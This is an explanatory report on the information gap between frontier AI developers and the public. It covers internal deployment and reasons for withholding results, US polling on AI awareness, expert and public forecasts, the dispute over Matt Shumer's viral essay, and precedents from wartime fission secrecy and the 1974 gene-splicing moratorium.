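# What the public knows about frontier AI research, and why researchers limit what they publish

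## What the information gap is and why researchers hold results back

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The few companies that build them are the first to learn what a new model can do and how it fails. They publish some of this knowledge late, some only in part, and some never. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, held models far more powerful than any they had put on sale. She based this on the accounts of more than two dozen unnamed sources.

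Scientists were withholding results from publication long before AI. Nuclear physicists did so just before the Second World War, and AI developers now give some of the same reasons.

### Three gaps in public knowledge

Some people have heard little about AI of any kind, and polls can measure how many. This awareness gap has little to do with secrecy, since it would remain even if every developer published everything. Ordinary news coverage can narrow it.

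There is an experience gap between the AI models people use and the best ones available to them. Someone who sees a free chatbot get a simple question wrong may assume that is the best AI can do, although stronger models are already on sale. Developers also release models to different customers at different times. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional work and for use inside other products on 17 November 2026, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and on 23 November it began offering ChatGPT users a version of Sol for everyday conversation.

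The access gap means that people who do not work for a developer, including experts and regulators, cannot use its unreleased models or see the results of tests on them. The company itself may use these models every day. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, whose staff might then use it to write code or run research. The paper quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review with 96 authors: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." The 2026 edition found that developers often keep key information proprietary, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

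An unreleased model is much harder for outsiders to know about than a released one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that a product generates public information once it is on the market. Users complain, academics run experiments, journalists write stories and competitors reverse-engineer the product. A model used only internally generates none of this information, so outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them.

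Outsiders also cannot work out the rest by studying the released product. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training other models. Staff can also keep changing an internal system from week to week, so there may be no fixed version for an outsider to ask about. Kwon and Casper, who describe this difficulty, could not inspect the systems either, and argue from the texts of laws and companies' public remarks.

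Experts are better informed than the general public or a legislator without industry contacts, but their knowledge is incomplete and depends on whom they know. In *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a researcher describes following published work and rumours and talking constantly to people at frontier companies. He says the people he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally reveal what seems to be important proprietary information.

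### What a developer can withhold

A company can announce a model without releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that in August 2025 OpenAI had a system that reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public knew about the system and that its release was months away.

Sometimes the public also gets a model before the safety information about it. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, their own report on the model's capabilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. In 2025, however, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. In Google's case, the disclosure lag, the time between a developer learning something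 and telling the public, lasted weeks.

It is less clear whether companies are becoming more secretive overall. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said that they were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and noted that the US federal government did not require them to be transparent. Seven months later, the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted staff of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, praising OpenAI for what it had recently published. One, speaking personally, called the quantity of data incredible. Both judgements can be true, because a company can publish more each year while the gap between what it knows and what it publishes also grows.

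### Six reasons for withholding

Much of the vocabulary for the harm that publication can do comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Information can meet this definition even if publishing it would do more good than harm. The definition also covers more than detailed instructions. Bostrom observes that learning something is possible can prompt a capable group to work on it, and that renewed attention to a published fact can show an attacker where to look.

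His catalogue includes the danger that a rival will obtain a firm's intellectual property. A company that speaks of information hazards may therefore mean a danger to the world or to its own sales, so it helps to consider the possible reasons separately.

The most obvious reason to hold results back is that other people could misuse them. A developer may withhold a model or method that somebody could use to break into computers or build a weapon, or may release it in stages, publishing smaller or weaker versions first while watching for abuse. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public after it had exposed thousands of unfixed flaws in common software, and shared a version with selected companies to help them strengthen their defences, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026).

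Fear of public alarm can also keep people quiet, either because they think panic is harmful in itself or because frightened voters might demand severe rules. AI Frontiers says the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 helped turn opinion against nuclear power and warns of a similar backlash after an AI disaster, but it concludes that government should set standards early. There is little direct evidence of this motive. The closest example comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

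In any science, researchers are justified in delaying a result while they doubt that it is correct, because a false announcement wastes other people's work and damages their own reputations. This reason no longer applies once they have finished checking. For example, the physicists of LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detected a gravitational wave in September 2015 and announced it in February 2016, after testing the result.

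Companies hold some results back to protect their commercial advantage. A rival who learns how a company trains its models can copy its methods, and a rival who learns how far the company has got can plan accordingly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because, he argued, the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Frontier developers typically guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

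Companies also withhold information to protect unreleased work from theft. AI Frontiers put the cost of training a frontier model at close to a billion dollars in 2025, which makes a finished model an attractive target. Details of where it is stored and who has access to it would help a thief. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

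Finally, researchers may limit what they publish in the hope of avoiding government restrictions. One way is prepublication review, in which an employer, an agency or a committee checks a paper before its authors may publish it. In 1981 an American study group recommended that cryptographers submit their papers to the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, for review. The group preferred a voluntary scheme to a legally required one.

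### Stated and operative reasons

A developer can have several of these reasons at once, and the one it states may not be the one that drove its decision. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Mythos to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, citing the danger of cyberattacks. *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, an article in the technology newsletter Big Technology, asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for a shortage of the computing power needed to serve the model to everyone. It offered no evidence for either suspicion, and it mentioned reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve had warned major banks about the model, a sign that officials took the danger seriously.

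Companies do not always profit from secrecy. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues that a frontier model has only a few months on the market before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay is costly (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Ball is right, a company that holds back a finished model gives up income, which is some evidence that its stated reasons are sincere. That evidence is weaker if the company lacked the computers to sell the model widely anyway.

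Outsiders cannot know a developer's motives, but they can compare its stated reason with what it did next, because most of these reasons allow some disclosure. A company that fears misuse can still warn the people who would have to defend against it. Anthropic did this with Mythos. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios that the security industry needed to understand what was coming, since he expected other developers to release models of similar power within six to 18 months. Bostrom adds a practical reason for such openness, which is that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can persuade an adversary that it is valuable.

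A company worried about competitors can show its results to a regulator in confidence. A company worried about theft can describe what its model does without revealing how it is built or guarded, and one that doubts a result can say when it expects to finish checking it. If a developer gives a reason for withholding results but refuses even the disclosures that reason allows, it is fair to suspect that the developer has another reason.

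### Oversight and the four questions

Democratic oversight here means that legislators, regulators, courts, the press and voters can learn what developers do, judge it, and change it. Each of these abilities depends on the one before it. A legislature with the power to change a company's conduct may not use that power because nobody told its members there was anything to change.

In practice, outsiders often learn about frontier AI research by accident. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that after Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on his fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. He was reacting to what unnamed people had chosen to tell a journalist. By contrast, Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission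 keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. They find that oversight of internal AI systems faces a circular problem, because regulators need information to exercise oversight but need oversight to compel companies to provide it.

Some laws try to narrow this information gap by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents. These are serious events involving an AI model, though each law defines them differently. People disagree about how much of this information must reach voters, rather than only officials who can keep it secret.

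Cases of withholding differ a good deal, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the scientists or the company know, and how sure were they of it?
2. Whom did they tell, and when? Colleagues, business partners, governments and the public may all hear at different times.
3. Which reason did they give for holding back?
4. Who outside could check what they said?

Outsiders may be able to check one claim about a model but not another. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The problem had been open for more than 150 years. The communities around Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the argument. Exame pointed out that their work supports the proof but does not establish whether the model that helped produce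 it is safe.

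## What surveys show the public knows about AI progress

Nearly every American adult has heard of AI, but someone can see it in the news every day without knowing what current models can do, or who builds them and how. Pollsters have asked about all of these, mostly in the United States, and people do worse as the questions get more specific.

### Having heard of AI

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 how much they had heard or read about AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). 48% said "a lot", up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% said "a little". Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, and such changes can affect answers. But the share saying "a lot" had already reached 47% in 2025 under the old wording, so the new wording explains little of the rise.

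People who have heard a lot about AI may have heard about quite different things. When people were asked which technology first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. The centre listed the answers that at least 3% of people gave, and the list has no separate category for AI that writes software or carries out research, the work developers value most inside their own companies.

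Many people who know of AI do not use it. In the same survey, 51% said they did not use chatbots. Other pollsters report much higher use because they count more things as AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans online on 7 April 2026 and included recommendation systems and voice assistants among its examples of AI tools. It found that 81% had used such a tool at some point and 18% used one daily. A heading on its results wrongly gives 81% as the figure for daily use.

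In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69% of respondents had followed AI companies' calls for a slowdown. They could have followed this news without learning much about the models that worried the companies.

People find it harder to name a danger that the pollster has not mentioned. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of threats to human survival, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, "robots" or "computers". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

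These surveys had only 300 participants each. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the latest figure would be about five percentage points either way. The three-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could then be due to chance, but the ten-point rise in 2026 probably would not be. But the samples were not random. The Observatory recruits participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. These people may spend more time online and read more about AI than most Americans.

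A margin of error does not account for this kind of bias, which can be severe. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, describes a poll open to anyone who signed up, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it recruited at random, 3% agreed. The Observatory says the 34% is not very meaningful alone and puts more weight on the increase. That is reasonable if the mix of people on Prolific has stayed much the same.

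Far more people express concern when the pollster raises the danger first. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. People who had never considered the idea before the question could still say it concerned them, so the combined 73% is a poor measure of what respondents already knew.

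### Knowing how AI works and who builds it

Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries about their knowledge of AI but did not test it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 68% agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is, and 53% said they knew which types of products and services use it.

YouGov's April survey did include a narrow test of knowledge. YouGov told people that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked them, without looking it up, what the letters stood for. The answer is "large language model", a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce more text. Only 34% got it right, and 48% were not sure. Among Generation Z, 60% knew the answer, compared with 18% of baby boomers.

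The question tests vocabulary. The journalist Taylor Lorenz told YouGov that people do not need to know what "LLM" stands for to use one or understand its purpose. Someone could also know the term without knowing how much such a model can now do.

Many Americans are also unsure which country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Of these, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. It is difficult to mark the first three answers right or wrong, because "more advanced" could refer to the best models, the number of good models or how widely a country uses them.

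Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and let them answer that they did not know enough to say. The share who gave that answer fell from 54% in April 2025 to 46% in March 2026. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 US adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026, according to Roser's list of surveys.

The fall does not show that people had become better informed. Over the same period, more Americans reached a judgement about AI's leaders. The share who said these leaders did not represent them rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. But people rated their own knowledge of AI about the same as a year earlier, with 45% saying they knew a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47% in 2025.

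Quinnipiac also found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The question applied to any business that uses AI, including a bank with a customer-service chatbot, so the result does not show whether people know that frontier developers have models they have not released.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 mostly asked how people felt about AI. Between 9 and 13 October, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults for ABC News and The Washington Post; 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about trust in the heads of major AI companies. That month, Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one. People can distrust an industry because they know a lot about it or very little, and these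 questions do not distinguish between the two.

### What experts and the public expect

Forecasts are a better indication of how capable people think AI is, because anyone who underestimates today's models will probably expect later ones to arrive slowly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed all three groups between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

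The question uses a measure developed by the testing organisation METR. METR estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, gives the tasks to a model, and calculates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The hours refer to human working time, so a model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in minutes. Its score may not apply to work other than software.

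| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks at 80% success | Median forecast of the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours | 69.8% |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours | 42.0% |

The public expects the eight-hour mark seven years later than the experts do, and the experts themselves may be too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before it closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. That one model doubled the record, and fewer than two more doublings would bring it to eight hours. Progress could still slow, but if it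 does not, the public's forecast is more than seven years too late.

Stanford HAI reports that the public's views matched the experts' in only 9% of cases across earlier LEAP forecasts of AI capabilities. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's figure was 10%.

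The Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize, were an exception. The public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one by 2030, although the experts expected AI to score higher on a test of difficult mathematics by then. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Levent Alpöge presented a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026 with Claude's help. If the proof is correct, this happened 14 years before 2040, and the public's forecast was more accurate than the experts'.

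Experts also disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between individual experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. Those leaders may exaggerate because they have products to sell and investors to attract, but they have also seen unreleased models that most of the panel has not. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the disagreement comes from that access.

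The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after critics objected to how it had framed one question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The public also had to estimate a technical measure that most of them had probably never seen before, so their median of 2037 may involve a lot of guesswork.

Greater awareness of AI has not changed the public's expectations much. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the public, experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are an example of level 7 and electricity of level 8. Over those nine months the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

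### Why using AI does not close the gap

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, but in surveys, people who use AI know only a little more about it than those who do not. In YouGov's poll, 41% of daily AI users knew what LLM stood for, seven points more than Americans in general. In Pew's June survey, 28% of chatbot users were unsure whether China or the United States was ahead, compared with 38% of non-users, but both groups were equally likely to name China.

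Part of the explanation is that most people use AI without paying for it, and companies often reserve their strongest models for subscribers. Michigan Public (2026) reported that only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026. When Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, asked audiences in 2023 who had used the free version of ChatGPT, almost everyone raised a hand, but almost no one did for GPT-4, the stronger paid model. He argued that free users were missing why AI seemed so important to the few who had tried the advanced systems (quoted in Willison, 2023).

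Figures from OpenAI later showed that few ChatGPT users used its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and so do better on difficult questions. Until OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users generally had to pick such a model from a menu. After the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

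These are daily figures, so more people will have tried a reasoning model at least once. They are also more than a year old, and nobody outside OpenAI could check them. They still suggest that price was only part of the problem, because most Plus subscribers had paid for the better models but did not use them on a given day. The figures became public almost by accident, when Altman gave them while answering complaints about new limits on paying customers, as Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) explains.

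A single product can also contain models of very different strength. Willison (2026) pointed out in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. He wrote that the voice model is not the smartest one, although people naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is.

Even people who use the best model may see little of its recent improvement. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave two reasons in a post that Willison quoted. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check, and a computer can test a program much more easily than it can score an essay or a piece of advice. Programming is also worth more to business customers, so developers put more effort into it. When YouGov gave people a list of uses for conversational AI, 25% said they had used it to summarise something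 and 19% to look for recipes. These people may not notice much difference in a newer model.

By the autumn of 2026 the free models were much better than those of 2023. Dupple's *10 Best Free AI Tools in 2026 (No Credit Card Needed)* (2026), a buyers' guide, listed GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the free offerings of the three best-known chatbots. In the newsletter post *If I had absolutely no money I'd use*, Ruben says that Sonnet 5 is not a good model and notes that Anthropic keeps its Opus and Fable models for subscribers. Willison (2026), however, reported that Anthropic says Sonnet 5 performs close to Opus 4.8, though it is much less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. If that is right, people who use free Claude get a fair idea of its general ability but see almost none of the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos models.

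### The dispute over Matt Shumer's essay

The most widely read argument about this gap was an essay by Matt Shumer, head of the AI start-up OthersideAI, dated 9 February 2026. According to New York magazine's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), it had 73 million views on X within days, by the platform's not always reliable count. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) called the gap between public perception and reality "enormous" and dangerous, because it kept people from preparing. He said he could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to find it finished. He argued that most people had missed this partly because the free version of AI was over a year behind the paid one.

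Jared Newman, in Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026), called that last claim "provably false" and said people could learn a lot about the state of AI without a subscription. Altman's figures partly support Newman, since free users had been able to use reasoning models since August 2025. But Shumer was closer to the truth about what people used, because most free users were not using those models on a given day, and voice mode was about two years out of date.

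Other critics thought Shumer had exaggerated what the paid models could do. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could build complex apps without errors. Shumer had cited METR's measurements of how long a task models could do, without mentioning that they required a model to succeed only half the time. Marcus, a prominent sceptic of LLMs, still agreed that something had changed recently and that the newest systems could work with less supervision.

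In Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, Harry McCracken describes testing Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Shumer had praised, on the history of newspaper comics, a subject he knows well. It repeatedly matched cartoonists with the wrong strips. On the same day, it wrote a critique of Shumer's essay that raised weaknesses McCracken had not thought of. One person's test proves little, but it shows how trying a model on only one task can lead someone to underrate it or trust it too much.

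Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accepted that AI could do complex work at record speed. They objected to the comparison with Covid and to Shumer's claim that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future, arguing that anyone with a smartphone could now build software. Both claims can be true, because wide access to a product lets people do more with it but gives them no say in what its developer builds next or withholds.

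Shumer had an interest in promoting AI, and he wrote the essay with a good deal of help from it. According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*, the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle thought the AI's help supported his case, because it was telling if an AI-written article could cause such a stir. Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, however. Shumer was probably right that many people judged AI by old or weak models, but he gave his readers too little warning of how often the best ones still failed.

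### Questions that pollsters have not asked

None of these surveys asked people whether they knew that AI companies use unreleased models, or how long they thought a company might wait before disclosing a serious failure. None of them checked people's beliefs about what current models can do against a list of facts.

A pollster could write such a test using, for example, ten statements about what AI had done by a certain date, some true and some false, and repeat it each year with new statements. Comparing free users, subscribers and people who use AI for programming would show how much each group learns from experience. The pollster could take the correct answers about released models from published tests, but only the developer would know the correct answers about unreleased ones.

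## Fission, gene splicing and cryptography: scientists who limited publication before AI

University scientists have also kept results from the public, even though they build their reputations by publishing. In 1940 American physicists began holding back papers on uranium. In 1974 biologists publicly announced that they were postponing some experiments in gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. By the end of the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing researchers in cryptography, the science of codes, to limit what they published.

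### Fission, 1939 to 1942

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Physicists soon realized that if each fission released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei. Such a chain reaction might supply the energy for a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. When news of fission reached New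 York in January 1939, Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied, "Nuts!"

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep results out of the journals if fission turned out to release neutrons. He said they had reached no definite conclusions and that he would cable if they did. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish such results, but the two men's surviving letters show that Szilard asked for much less. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons.

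The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publishing the papers.

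On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist working with Szilard, cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised to support the plan, as did a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to help.

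### One refusal ends the ban

Joliot cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that those physicists had seen only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and asked again. Joliot answered that he favoured publishing at once.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official US government account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He did not think anyone could keep privately circulated papers from Germany and the Soviet Union. On 19 April he wrote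 to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work.

Joliot's refusal was enough to end the attempt to withhold results. Szilard wanted the Americans to keep withholding theirs, since they could then read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs. Szilard expected this to change Joliot's mind. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. George Pegram, the senior physicist they had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers were published.

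A voluntary ban is fragile because those who keep to it give up credit and funding, and they protect very little once one capable group publishes. On 22 April, French physicists published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It prompted George Thomson to warn the British government, and in Germany it led to one letter to the education ministry and another to the War Office.

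Weart judges that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That may be generous, because fission was discovered in Germany and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves, although Weart notes that the experiment was difficult and only a few laboratories would have tried it. A ban might have delayed German work by some months.

### The journals' scheme of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940, Szilard held back his own paper, which gave detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication before they were established. The US government had a uranium committee by then, but it left decisions about publication to the physicists. At the committee's April meeting, an admiral attending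 as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. They did not realise that it was the first step towards making plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a publications committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and proposed a voluntary review in which they would send him papers related to fission. His committee would circulate the papers by post for comment, clear the harmless ones and hold back the rest, which a limited number of researchers could still read. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public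 spirit.

Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". According to APS News (2024), the withheld studies appeared in 1946, so some authors waited about six years for public credit.

In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when Pegram later made the same request. German scientists afterwards mismeasured carbon's absorption, rejected it and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity.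 Weart writes that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. However, the Germans could have found their own error, and even with the correct figure they would still have had to build a reactor.

The physicists were fairly sure that a reactor could work but much less sure about a bomb. They shared their results with one another but withheld them from everyone else because, they said, a wartime enemy might use them. Breit's reviewers could check whether a paper was dangerous because they were physicists from several institutions. Neither Congress nor the public had any part in the decision.

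### Silence as a signal

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover a new kind of fission in 1940, noticed during the war that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb project, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995 when he reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

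Flerov could draw this conclusion because American physicists had previously published so much. An expert who knew the open questions, and which physicists were working on them, could see that a whole field had stopped publishing. The censorship was also public knowledge. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

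Flerov's letter probably did not change Soviet policy. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. The Soviet government also had better information. By October 1941 its spies had obtained one of two British reports on the military use of atomic energy, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the institute where Flerov worked. Other Soviet scientists had not needed the clue. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) proposed military work on atomic energy 14 months before Flerov wrote to Stalin.

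Newspapers had published some of what the journals later withheld. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet researchers learned of the American and German programmes from a 1940 article in *The New York Times*.

Szilard had drawn an inference like Flerov's two years earlier. In April 1940 he drafted letters asking Joliot to reconsider his policy of publishing, because Germany was reportedly preventing publication on uranium and doing its research in secret. Breit's practice of allowing harmless papers to be published could make a gap less obvious, but it could not hide the absence of a whole line of research from someone looking for it.

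### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

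In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

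The signatories had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and said their concern rested on judgements about potential risk. Unlike Szilard, they asked scientists to stop certain experiments and told the public why. Critics who thought the danger exaggerated, or the pause too narrow, could therefore read the argument and answer it. Most laboratories appear to have complied. A single refusal would also have done less damage to a pause on experiments than to a ban on publishing, because a laboratory that broke the pause would gain a lead but would not make everyone else's caution pointless.

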